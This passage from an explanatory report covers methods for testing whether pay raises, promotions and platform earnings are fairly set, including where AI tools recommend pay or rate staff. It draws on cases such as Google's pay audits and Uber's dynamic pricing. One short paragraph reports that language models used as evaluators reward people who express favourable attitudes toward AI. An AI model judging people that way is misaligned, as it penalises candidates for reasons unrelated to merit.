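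Managers seem to divide raises differently depending on whether their budget is stated as a percentage or a dollar amount. Hayden Gunnell, Karl Schuhmacher and Kristy Towry asked 47 MBA students to divide $30,800 in raises among two men and two women who did the same job equally well. The men already earned more, and the students received no justification for the gap. Texas McCombs' *Accounting Move Promotes Equal Pay for Equal Work* reports that students who saw the budget as 5% of salaries widened the average gap by $1,636, while those who saw it as a dollar amount narrowed it by $91. In Emory Goizueta Business School's *Why Shrinking the Pay Gap is a Question of Dollars, Not Percentages*, Towry attributes this to raises clustering around the stated percentage. In that exercise, a 5% raise is $5,800 for Martha, who earns $116,000, and $9,600 for Gary, who earns $192,000.

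This was a small classroom exercise, although a second experiment with junior and senior loan officers gave similar results. Dollar budgets also shrink pay differences that the company can justify. Still, software that recommends "4%" uses the percentage framing, which did worse, and showing managers the dollar amount beside it would take little effort.

### Separating the AI's effect from everything else

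Most of the gap in this year's salaries may be decades old, so it is weak evidence about the software the company uses now. The effect of the AI shows up in raises and in offers to new hires. The tester should compare the adjusted gap in the AI's recommendations, in the final awards, and in the awards from the years before the company adopted the system.

Suppose women's raises were 0.4 percentage points lower than those of comparable men in each of the two years before adoption. In the first year with AI, the recommended raises for women are 0.1 points lower than those for comparable men, and the final awards are 0.3 points lower. The recommendations are more equal than the managers' old decisions, but the managers undid two-thirds of that improvement. A tester who looked only at the recommendations would think the tool had cut the gap by three-quarters, when the gap in final awards fell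 by only one-quarter.

Even the remaining improvement of 0.1 points may not be due to the AI. If a division that has not yet adopted the system also went from 0.4 to 0.3, something else probably changed, such as the labor market or a new pay policy. Subtracting that division's change from the adopting division's leaves an estimated effect of zero. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2024) used it to study firms that gained access to a tool showing market salaries for each job title, and found that the tool reduced the spread of salaries by 25%. A narrower spread is not necessarily fairer, but the same design would work for measuring effects on pay gaps.

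It is safer to assign the system to managers at random. Alfitian and colleagues did this in the technology firm's salary review of January 2020, with 623 managers. Their recommendations came from a fixed formula and not from AI, but the managers' situation was much the same: software proposed a raise and they could change it. For each employee, the formula gave

raise in dollars = (1 − *p*²) × *k*,

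where *p* is the employee's position in the salary range for the job, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and *k* is an amount fixed for each range and country. With a range of $50,000 to $70,000 and *k* at $2,400, someone on $55,000 would get $2,250, or 4.1%, and someone on $65,000 would get $1,050, or 1.6%. Sex played no part in the formula.

In the control group, where every manager received the same percentage budget, women got raises about 12% smaller than those of men with the same job and position in the range, though the interval is wide, from about 4% to 19%. All the other managers received budgets based on the formula. The gap was 86% smaller than in the control group when managers saw only their total budget, and 78% smaller when they saw a suggested range for each employee. It disappeared when they saw an exact figure for each employee.

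Most of this effect seems to have come from moving money between teams, toward managers whose staff were low in their salary ranges, rather than from the recommendations. Only about 9% of employees whose managers saw an exact figure received exactly that raise. An employer that introduces AI recommendations and new budgets in the same year will also have difficulty separating their effects unless some managers get only one of the two.

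The study includes two more checks worth copying. Managers could have used their separate promotion budget to cancel out the new raises, so the researchers looked at everyone's salary after the whole review. They found no sign of this. They also confirmed that stronger performers still received larger raises. In the control group, the gap appeared only under male managers, which makes it harder to say what the formula corrected. However, the researchers knew the sex of only 40% of the managers.

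A comparison of raises should also take into account where each person's salary falls in the pay range. *The diversity paradox*, a 2025 paper on raises and gender diversity, uses equity theory to argue that women may get larger raises than men because they start lower in their ranges. Larger raises can therefore be a sign that women are catching up, so a tester should look at salary levels before concluding that the software favors women.

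### No field study yet of AI-set pay inside firms

No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how pay gaps inside a firm changed after AI began to recommend or set pay. The closest attempt took place on a job platform whose algorithm suggested wages to employers based on past postings, including whether the employer wanted a man or a woman. Chiplunkar (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions*, registered a trial limited to postings for women. Employers saw either the usual suggestion, one based on postings for men, or none. The platform lost interest after a one-month pilot in 2022, and the researchers have posted no results.

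The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reviewed 500 vendors of AI for managing workers and identified 20 whose products were highly likely to use machine learning to set pay from surveillance data. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that language models recommend higher salaries for men than for equally qualified women. Neither study examined what workers were actually paid as a result, so an employer that buys such a system today has to produce its own evidence.

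### Pay audits in court

The public learns the details of most pay audits only when someone sues. In a case against Oracle, experts for the women suing used a regression to argue that the women earned roughly $13,000 a year less than men in the same job code, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022). At a trial over racism at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, an economics professor testified that the company's Black workers in the state earned 4.37% less than their white counterparts, according to Law360's *Black Tesla Workers In Calif. Fired At Higher Rates, Judge Told*. In December 2026 the judge tentatively found that Tesla had discriminated, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Could Owe Millions After Judge Tentatively Finds It Discriminated* (2026), but that does not by itself mean the judge accepted the 4.37% figure.

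Google is the most instructive example because algorithms propose its employees' pay and the company has published how it tests the results. Google says a model proposes each person's salary, bonus and stock from inputs such as role, location and performance. Managers can change the amounts from a discretionary budget if they give a reason. Before the amounts become final, analysts run a separate regression of total pay for each combination of job family and level, adjusting for factors such as tenure, location and performance ratings. They test only groups with at least 30 employees in total and at least 5 in each demographic group being compared.

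The US Labor Department accused Google in 2017 of underpaying women. In *Our focus on pay equity* (2017), Eileen Naughton, a Google vice president, replied that the company's latest analysis had covered 52 major job categories and found no gender pay gap. The job site Glassdoor supported Google with an analysis of salaries reported by Google employees, according to eWeek's *Google Denies Labor Department Claim of Unequal Pay for Women*. Critics noticed that a later analysis left out 11% of staff because their job groups were too small or too unbalanced. Many of those left out would be among the best paid, according to Silicon Republic's *Google claims to have closed its gender pay gap*.

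Later audits covered more people and did find gaps.

| Audit | Staff covered | Employees who got more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 91% | 10,677 | $9.7 million |
| 2019 | 93% | 2% of staff | $5.1 million |
| 2020 | not given | almost 3,400 | $4.4 million |

The 2018 figures come from Google's *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably*, the 2019 figures from Setty's *Our annual pay equity review* (2019), and the 2020 figures from Fortune (2022). The 2018 result surprised many people because the largest group Google flagged was male software engineers at one level, who had received less discretionary money from their managers than women had. Comparing the model's amounts with the final amounts showed where that gap arose. Nearly half of that year's adjustments addressed discrepancies in offers to new hires.

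Meanwhile, the women suing Google relied on very different numbers. Their economist, David Neumark, estimated that women were paid about $16,800 a year less than similarly situated men, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Women suing Google over gender bias win class-action status* (2021). Google's method could miss much of such a gap because it adjusts for performance ratings, which may reflect managers' bias, and raises pay only where a job group's gap is statistically significant, which is hard to show in a group of 30.

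Both sides used job codes, but Google used them inconsistently. Its audits treat people with the same code as doing the same job. In court, however, it argued that they were not necessarily doing substantially similar work. The judge rejected that argument when allowing the women to sue as a group, as Seyfarth Shaw's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026) reports.

Google settled in 2022 for $118 million, or about $7,600 before legal fees for each of about 15,500 women in 236 job titles. The company admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Daily Journal's *Google agrees to pay $118M to settle female workers’ class action* (2022), and the case ended without a ruling on whose regression was right. Google also agreed to have an outside economist review its pay studies and an independent expert examine how it assigns new hires to levels, according to the women's lawyers in Lieff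 Cabraser's *Plaintiffs and Google Agree to $118 Million Settlement* (2022). The second review shows what the women thought the audits had missed. If a company hires a woman one level too low and pays her the normal salary for that level, a regression that adjusts for level will not detect the underpayment.

An August 31, 2026 lawsuit makes a similar claim about one person. A Black executive in Massachusetts alleges that Google underpaid her for years because it had assigned her the wrong role profile, the description that determines her salary range. *AI tool exposed years of suppressed pay, Google executive claims* (Romero, 2026) summarizes the complaint. The executive says she discovered the error when Google asked her to draft parts of her self-assessment with an internal AI tool. The tool required her role profile but did not analyze or set her pay.

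Her salary was $248,000, slightly above the middle of the $232,000 to $261,000 range for her assigned profile. The range for the profile that she says matched her work was $251,000 to $279,000, which would put her $3,000 below the minimum. She also alleges that her manager cut her recommended base pay to give a non-Black colleague more. Comparing the recommendations with the final awards could confirm or refute this. As of September 1, 2026, the day after she sued, no court had ruled on her claims. If her claims are true, a residual calculated from her recorded job would have shown nothing unusual, and only a check of her actual duties would have revealed that her profile was wrong.

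## Testing whether promotion is fair

A pay regression that adjusts for job level takes everyone's level as given, so it can't show whether the company promotes people fairly. That can leave out most of the pay gap. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) found that differences in job level accounted for about 70% of the pay gap between men and women at a large North American retail chain.

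### Following people through the stages

Promotion usually takes several stages. The company decides who is eligible, managers or software rate those people, someone draws up a shortlist, and a manager chooses from it. A tester should calculate the impact ratio, here the women's selection rate divided by the men's, both at each stage and for the whole process. In one invented company, the ratio is 0.9 at every stage.

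| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff in the job | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Eligible | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highly rated | 400 | 324 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Shortlisted | 200 | 146 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Promoted | 100 | 66 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

If a promotion process has four stages and the ratio between two groups' selection rates is 0.9 at each, every stage passes the four-fifths rule but the whole process fails it, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66. A vendor that audits only its shortlisting software would correctly report a ratio of 0.9, and the employer might never learn the overall ratio.

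The last stage is pay on promotion. Suppose the company gives everyone it promotes a 15% raise, and before promotion the promoted men earned $76,000 on average and the women $70,000. The men gain an average of $11,400 and the women $10,500. Averaged over everyone who started in the job, the raises come to $1,140 per man and about $690 per woman, a ratio of 0.61. The tester should also compare the new salaries, since the promoted men now earn an average of $87,400 and the women $80,500 for the same job.

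The result of a fairness test depends on who is counted as a candidate. In *The Gender Promotion Gap*, Hospido, Laeven and Lamo (2022) used European Central Bank staff records and found a gender gap in who applied for promotion. A test that counts only applicants would miss such a gap. It would also miss unequal access to the work that makes people promotable, such as leading projects. *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work* (2025) found this unequal access crucial in explaining promotion gaps at a financial institution.

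Bias at an early stage can also make a later stage look fairer than it is. If managers demand more of a woman before they rate her highly, the women who reach the shortlist will be stronger on average than the men. A manager who then promotes equal shares of both is being too hard on the women, even though the ratio at that stage is 1.0. To detect this, the company must record everyone in the pool at each stage, including the people the software left off the shortlist.

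### Whether chance could explain the gap

Once the tester has a ratio, the next question is how easily it could have arisen by chance. The usual test divides the gap in promotion rates by its standard error:

z = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*w*)).

Here *p* is the overall promotion rate, and *m* and *w* are the numbers of men and women considered. If sex made no difference to promotion, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

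| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Men promoted | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1,600 of 10,000 (16%) |
| Women promoted | 10 of 100 (10%) | 675 of 5,000 (13.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| z | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Probability of so large a gap by chance | 23% | below 0.01% |
| 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points | −2.7 to 12.7 | 1.3 to 3.7 |

In the small company, the overall promotion rate is 40 ÷ 300, or 13.3%, and the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the five-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors. The company fails the four-fifths rule, but the tester can't conclude that it treats women worse. The tester also can't conclude that promotion is fair, because the confidence interval includes a gap of more than 12 points. With 30 men promoted, the result would have been significant only if seven or fewer women had been promoted, a ratio of 0.47. A test this weak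 would miss most of the unfairness worth finding, so the company should read the individual files and test again with more years of data.

The large company passes the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. If women had been promoted at the men's rate, 125 more of them would have moved up. The tester can conclude that the gap has a systematic cause, which could be length of service, location or the software. The next step is to find the stage where the gap arises and ask whether the company can justify it.

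The same pattern appeared among 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesaler, studied in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026). After the 2021 performance reviews, the company promoted 4.38% of the men and 3.78% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.1).

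Kordsmeyer and colleagues call the difference between men's and women's promotion rates negligible because the correlation between sex and promotion is only 0.015. That seems too dismissive, because this correlation is bound to be small when a company promotes only about 4% of its staff. Even if the wholesaler had promoted the same number of men and no women, the correlation would have been about 0.14, which is small by the usual conventions. Women would have received about 57 more promotions if they had been promoted at the men's rate.

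Exact probabilities are better for very small groups. In one of the earlier teams of six men and four women, both promotions would go to men a third of the time by chance (6/10 × 5/9), so that result is not evidence of unfairness. Across all ten teams, the standard deviation is about 2.1 promotions, so the women's shortfall of five gives a z of 2.4, which is statistically significant.

### Time to promotion

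The same calculation works with years in place of teams, which helps a company that promotes only a few people each year. Suppose 30 men and 20 women start in the same job, and the tester follows them for four years.

| Year in the job | Men waiting | Women waiting | Promotions | Women's expected number | Women's actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 7 | 3.0 | 2 |
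| 3 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Total | | | 26 | 12.5 | 7 |

Women made up 20 of the 50 people waiting in the first year, so with no difference between the sexes we would expect them to get two of the five promotions. The shortfall in any single year is far from statistically significant, but over four years women got 5.5 fewer promotions than expected, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 and a z of 2.4. This method is the log-rank test. A related method, Cox regression, can adjust for factors such as qualifications. A Cox hazard ratio of 0.7 would mean that, at any given moment, a woman still waiting was 30% less likely to get the next promotion than a comparable man still waiting.

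Time-to-promotion analysis can also detect delay. Suppose a company promotes all its analysts within five years, but men wait two and a half years on average and women three and a half. The impact ratio over five years is 1.0, but if promotion is worth $12,000 a year, women have lost an average of about $12,000 each compared with men.

People who leave without promotion count in the table only until they go. This is fair to both groups if leaving is unrelated to a person's prospects, but often it is related. At the retailer that Benson and colleagues studied, when a colleague under the same manager was promoted and they weren't, men were 32% more likely than usual to leave, and women with the same ratings were 12% more likely. When men with poor prospects leave, the men who remain seem to move up faster. The tester should therefore report how many people left in each group and repeat the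 calculation with the leavers counted as still waiting.

### Ratings of potential at a large retailer

The best-documented case of how a rating can produce a promotion gap comes from the retailer. Benson and colleagues had monthly records on 29,809 of its salaried, management-track employees from 2011 to 2015. Supervisors rated each employee's current performance and future potential as low, medium or high, and employees never saw their ratings. This system, called a Nine Box grid, is standard in large companies and in widely used personnel software. When a post became vacant, the manager often asked for a list of people with strong ratings.

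The annual promotion rate was 12.6% for men and 11.0% for women, a gap of 1.6 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.87. That passes the four-fifths rule, but women's share of jobs fell at each higher level, from 56% of entry-level workers to 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers.

Women were 7.4% more likely than men to have the top performance rating, so performance did not explain the gender gap in promotion. But they were 28% less likely to have the top rating for potential, which mattered more. The effect is clearest among the top performers, according to figures in Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025).

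| Top performers, by potential rating | Share of all men | Share of all women | Men's yearly promotion rate | Women's yearly promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| High | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |

Differences in potential ratings account for 0.9 points of the 1.6-point gap, or about 55%. That share falls to a third among people alike in performance, age, length of service, race and location.

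To check whether a real difference in potential justified women's lower ratings, Benson and colleagues followed people for another year. Women went on to earn higher performance ratings than men who had started with the same ratings for both performance and potential. The difference was small, about 0.03 points on a three-point scale, but precisely measured. It also held among people the company had promoted. Managers still rated the same women's potential lower the following year.

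Sales records suggest that managers did not inflate women's performance ratings. Among 1,062 employees who had both sales figures and ratings, women did about 10% better than men against their sales targets. Managers rated the women higher than the men for performance but lower for potential.

Some women may also have turned promotions down. This is plausible for jobs in another state, because women were 62% less likely than average to take one and potential ratings explained little of the difference. But 90% of promotions were within the same state, where the gap was smaller and potential ratings explained about 77% of it.

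Managers gave higher potential ratings to people they thought might quit, who were more often men, and this seems to have been partly an effort to keep them. It accounts for only 12% to 14% of the gap in potential ratings, so stereotypes may explain much of the rest. Another source of bias is how people judge passion for the job, a common sign of potential. Joyce He, Jon Jachimowicz and Celia Moore found that people's reactions to expressions of passion penalize women and favor men, according to the abstract in Lewis (2025), *Her Opportunities*.

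The pattern was different at the wholesaler, where men scored slightly higher on both performance and potential. The gap in potential was no longer significant once Kordsmeyer and colleagues accounted for differences between the company's 43 subsidiaries. In both companies, though, comparing people with the same ratings removes much of the promotion gap, so a tester should treat the ratings as a possibly tainted variable.

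### What a model would learn from such ratings

If a vendor trained a model on the retailer's records to predict promotions, the model would give a top performer about a 7% chance with a low potential rating and 25% with a medium one. A manager who wrongly rated a top-performing woman's potential as low instead of medium would therefore cut her predicted chance by nearly three-quarters.

Deleting sex from the data would not prevent this, and a calibration check would not reveal it. Men and women with the same pair of ratings had similar promotion rates, so the model's scores would match the actual rates fairly well in both groups. The model would also learn to favor people who seemed likely to leave, since the retailer promoted them more often, although they did not perform better afterward.

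The potential rating contains some information about future performance, which is lost if the rating is dropped. When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions using neither the rating nor employees' sex, the gender gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.6, but the expected performance of the people promoted also fell. In another simulation, they raised the potential rating of each top-performing woman by one level, unless it was already high. This closed the gap and improved expected performance. They don't propose it as a policy, since managers could mark women down in advance.

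Before a company uses ratings of employees' potential as a model input, it should repeat the retailer check and compare the later performance of men and women who had the same ratings. If women consistently do better, the ratings understate what they can do. Training the model to predict later performance instead of past promotions would help, but a model with no information about sex would still treat a low rating the same way for women and men.

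### Outcome tests

The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker introduced, compares how people perform after promotion. If a company sets a higher bar for women, the women who only just clear it should do better in the new job than the men who only just clear theirs. The test is useful because the tester doesn't need to know everything the manager knew about the candidates.

Huang, Mayer and Miller (2024), in *Gender Bias in Promotions*, applied this idea to about 72,000 mortgage loan officers and managers at more than 1,000 shadow banks (lenders that aren't ordinary banks). They found that biased firms held women at the margin of promotion to a higher standard than men, and that doing so hurt the firms.

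The test is about people at the margin, but most companies can observe only averages. Suppose a company considers 200 men and 200 women, and promotes anyone with at least a 60% chance of succeeding in the new job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with a 90% chance | 50 | 20 |
| Candidates with a 70% chance | 50 | 60 |
| Candidates below the bar | 100 | 120 |
| Promotion rate | 50% | 40% |
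| Success rate of those promoted | 80% | 75% |

The company holds everyone to the same bar, but the promoted women succeed less often because more men are far above it. A tester who compared the success rates of promoted men and women would wrongly conclude that the company had set a lower bar for women. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality.

Average success rates can also be equal when a company holds men and women to different standards. Suppose it promotes men who have at least a 70% chance of succeeding in the new role but requires 80% from women. If half the promoted men have a 90% chance and half have 70%, and every promoted woman has 80%, both groups succeed 80% of the time.

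One remedy is to compare men and women who were only just promoted. The retailer had more openings in some years than in others, so Benson and colleagues used promotion rates for the same job title in other stores to estimate the later performance of people who moved up only because openings were plentiful. Among these people, women scored about 0.05 points higher than men. The standard errors in the appendix imply a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.12, so this result is much weaker than the finding for women on average. A company whose software ranks candidates could instead compare the later performance of men and women just above the cutoff, if it promotes enough of them.

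*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), by Gaebler and Goel, offers a remedy that needs only averages. The tester concludes that women face a higher bar only if they are promoted at a lower rate *and* the promoted women do better afterward than the promoted men. In the table, women have the lower promotion rate but do worse afterward, so the tester correctly draws no conclusion. The rule would still miss the higher bar in the other example, where both groups succeed equally often. The rule also assumes that stronger evidence about a candidate points to a better candidate in the same way for both groups, as *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) explains in an audit of academic peer review.

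The measure of success can itself be biased. If managers underrate women before promotion, they may keep underrating them afterward, and the promoted women will look worse than they are. The company may also give women harder jobs, such as running stores with falling sales. A store's sales relative to a target adjusted for its location are a better measure than another rating from the same manager.

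### AI-written reviews and AI shortlists

Managers use AI to write the reviews and help set the ratings on which promotion depends. A survey of 1,000 managers by the learning company Headway found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. A similar survey a year earlier put the figure at 41%. HiBob, which sells personnel software, reports that AI informs 64% of performance ratings and 51% of promotions, according to The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). HiBob also says that 57% of personnel staff who used AI to review decisions had reconsidered someone passed over for promotion, but the figure doesn't show who those employees were or whether they were then promoted.

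There is much less research on AI performance evaluation than its use would suggest. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) describes a review that covered only nine empirical studies from 2019 to 2025. The systems were more consistent and predicted performance better, but employees did not automatically see them as fairer.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the rater. The researchers first asked the model to rate S&P 500 chief executives from 1 to 5. On an ordinary scale, about 60% got the middle rating, "meets expectations". When the instructions reserved the lowest rating for the worst 20%, the model gave it to only 0.2%. Having the model rate five executives at a time raised the share to only 0.8%. Human managers also tend to avoid giving low ratings.

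The model did far better with objective evidence. In an earlier experiment, online workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images on ten pages, and human raters saw the result for one page. The raters gave scores about 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the rating determined the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini was given the same information, and the bonus made no difference to its ratings. Its errors were about 9 points smaller than the humans' when no bonus was at stake and 13 points smaller when one was.

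Rilke and Sliwka's results suggest that AI is more useful for rating sales or completed work than for rating potential, which has no objective standard, though they did not test for gender bias. If a model gives almost everyone a 3 or a 4, the ratings can't separate the candidates, and the promotion decision will depend on something else. A tester should therefore look at the spread of AI ratings as well as the gap between groups.

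*ChatGPT writes performance feedback*, an early test by Textio, looked at gender. The company, which sells software for writing feedback, gave ChatGPT requests for performance reviews that differed only in the pronoun ("his", "her" or "their"). The replies were similar in more than 80% of cases. But real managers also supply notes, and this test would miss a model that turns biased notes into polished prose.

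No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured who wins promotion when AI draws up the shortlist. The nearest evidence is from hiring, where the results conflict. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) lists studies that found models favoring white women's names, scoring men's résumés lower, or giving less favorable advice for names associated with women and minorities. In a 2025 study it covers, simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. An employer can't predict from these studies which group its own shortlisting software will favor.

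A model may also be biased on traits other than sex or race. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that language models used as evaluators reward people who express favorable attitudes toward AI, even when those attitudes are irrelevant to merit. Instructions in the prompt did little to prevent this. In a promotion round, an engineer who is skeptical of AI could miss the shortlist as a result, and tests that compare men with women might not detect the bias.

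New York City requires an independent, published bias audit of automated promotion tools (*BiasLab*, 2026), but most employers will have to gather their own evidence. They can start by recording who was in the candidate pool before the software ranked it, who was shortlisted and who was promoted. If women are 40% of the pool, 30% of the shortlist and 30% of those promoted, the gap arose when the software made the shortlist.

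## Testing whether work and platform earnings are fairly shared

An employer may decide on salaries and promotions once a year, but it allocates work every day. Hours, busy shifts, trips and good projects all affect what people earn, now or later, and a test that compares only pay rates will miss these differences. Two drivers on the same rates can earn very different amounts because the software sends one of them more trips. Before comparing their earnings, the tester has to decide which hours to count.

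### Logged hours and engaged hours

On a ride-hailing platform, logged hours are the time a driver has the app open and is available for work. Engaged hours include only the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged hours | 40 | 40 |
| Engaged hours | 30 | 20 |
| Pay per engaged hour | £20 | £22 |
| Pay for the week | £600 | £440 |
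| Pay per logged hour | £15 | £11 |

Driver B looks 10% better paid per engaged hour, but earns 27% less for the same 40 hours. The two measures are linked:

pay per logged hour = pay per engaged hour × share of logged time engaged.

For driver A that is £20 × 75%, or £15, and for driver B £22 × 50%, or £11. A platform that pays nothing for waiting can take on more drivers at little cost. Passengers then get a car sooner, but each driver earns less, even though pay per engaged hour stays the same.

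Logged hours can also be misleading. A driver may leave the app open at home, turn down most offers, or run two apps at once, so the same hour of waiting appears in both companies' records. A tester should report both measures along with the share of offers the driver accepted, and should count overlapping time only once.

### Uber drivers in the UK before and after dynamic pricing

The most detailed outside evidence on platform pay comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study that compared the earnings of Uber drivers in the UK before and after the company changed how it set pay. Under the old system, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Uber now sets the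 passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it doesn't disclose.

Drivers can't see what passengers pay, so the researchers relied on data protection law, which lets people in the UK demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests on behalf of 258 drivers. Uber typically sent more than 40 files per driver. The researchers removed the names. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by timestamp. This gave them more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. They also asked 15 drivers what they wanted to know and used the answers to help choose what to measure.

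| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged hour, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per engaged hour, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's cut, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after and leave out drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

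Pay fell by 14% per logged hour but by only 3% per engaged hour. Dividing pay per logged hour by pay per engaged hour implies that drivers were engaged for about 60% of their logged time before the change and 53% after it. Had that share stayed at 60%, pay per logged hour would have fallen by about £0.66 instead of £3.14, so roughly four-fifths of the loss came from extra waiting. This is only a rough estimate. For someone with 24 engaged hours a week, it implies about five more hours of waiting, whereas Binns and colleagues estimate that weekly waiting has increased by just over one hour since 2022. They also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

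Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the amount it kept per hour rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This was possible because Uber took a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips. If it kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut would be 25%, but it would keep £17 of the £50, or 34%. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Binns and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the hourly figures for inflation, which may account for part of the rise.

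Drivers had also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and used them to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average, and negative if they are worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but a model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. One trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could in principle learn the new patterns.

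The −54 overstates the case for lasting unpredictability. Models trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 trips and 0.83 on 2024 trips, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made drivers' old knowledge useless. Some of the collapse may come from the model or from changes in Uber's records.

Binns and colleagues looked at inequality among 114 drivers who had records for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more, and their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers say this drop was larger than the one across all drivers. That makes sense only if these two figures, unlike the £22.20 and £19.06 for all drivers, are not adjusted for inflation, in which case the real loss was greater.

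The groups of 93 and 21 drivers had earned similar amounts before the change, and their pay then diverged. The researchers treat this as growing inequality, but sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell guarantees that the two groups will move apart, even if the changes were due to chance. A better test would be to calculate the Gini coefficient of hourly pay for all 114 drivers in each year. The drivers who did better had no clear advantage in hours or experience, but they accepted slightly more of the trips Uber offered them.

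### How far the Oxford evidence goes

The 258 drivers in the study, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, had all signed up with a campaign group. They were somewhat younger than London's private-hire drivers in general, and about as likely to be men. Drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer, but that tendency would have to be very strong to produce the result by itself. If equal numbers of UK drivers had gained and lost, losers would have to be 4.4 times as likely as winners to end up in the sample of 114 for it to contain 93 losers and 21 winners. This is possible in a group that campaigns over pay. The sample also leaves out anyone who quit during the two years, and those drivers may have done worse than the ones who stayed.

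Other changes over the same period also weaken a before-and-after comparison. Drivers told the researchers about an influx of new drivers, which alone would lengthen waits. Binns and colleagues accept that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. The finding about Uber's cut is more secure, since dynamic pricing by definition includes a cut that varies from trip to trip.

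The study's design also requires a clearer date for the change than is available. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Uber began fixing prices in advance of each trip in 2020 and introduced variable commission in the UK in 2022. If that is right, the "before" year already included part of the new system, and the comparison may understate its effect. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London before it finished the rollout elsewhere, so researchers could compare London with cities still on the old system, but they would need the date of the change in each city, which Uber has not published.

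Uber replied that it did not recognize the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what Uber and the driver received. Neither point answers the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer, and a weekly average can hide Uber keeping a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Uber has the records of all its drivers, so it could settle much of the dispute by publishing their pay per logged hour.

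Worker Info Exchange International commissioned a second estimate from the consultancy Oxera for a lawsuit against Uber. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports Oxera's finding that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and £3.44 an hour in real terms. The hourly loss is close to the Oxford figure of £3.14, but Oxera's estimate is evidence for one side of the case, and the two estimates may use some of the same drivers' data.

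### Earnings by neighborhood in Chicago

Chicago publishes records of ride-hailing trips, so a tester there doesn't need volunteers. But the records don't identify drivers, and they show what passengers paid rather than what drivers received. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare parts of the city.

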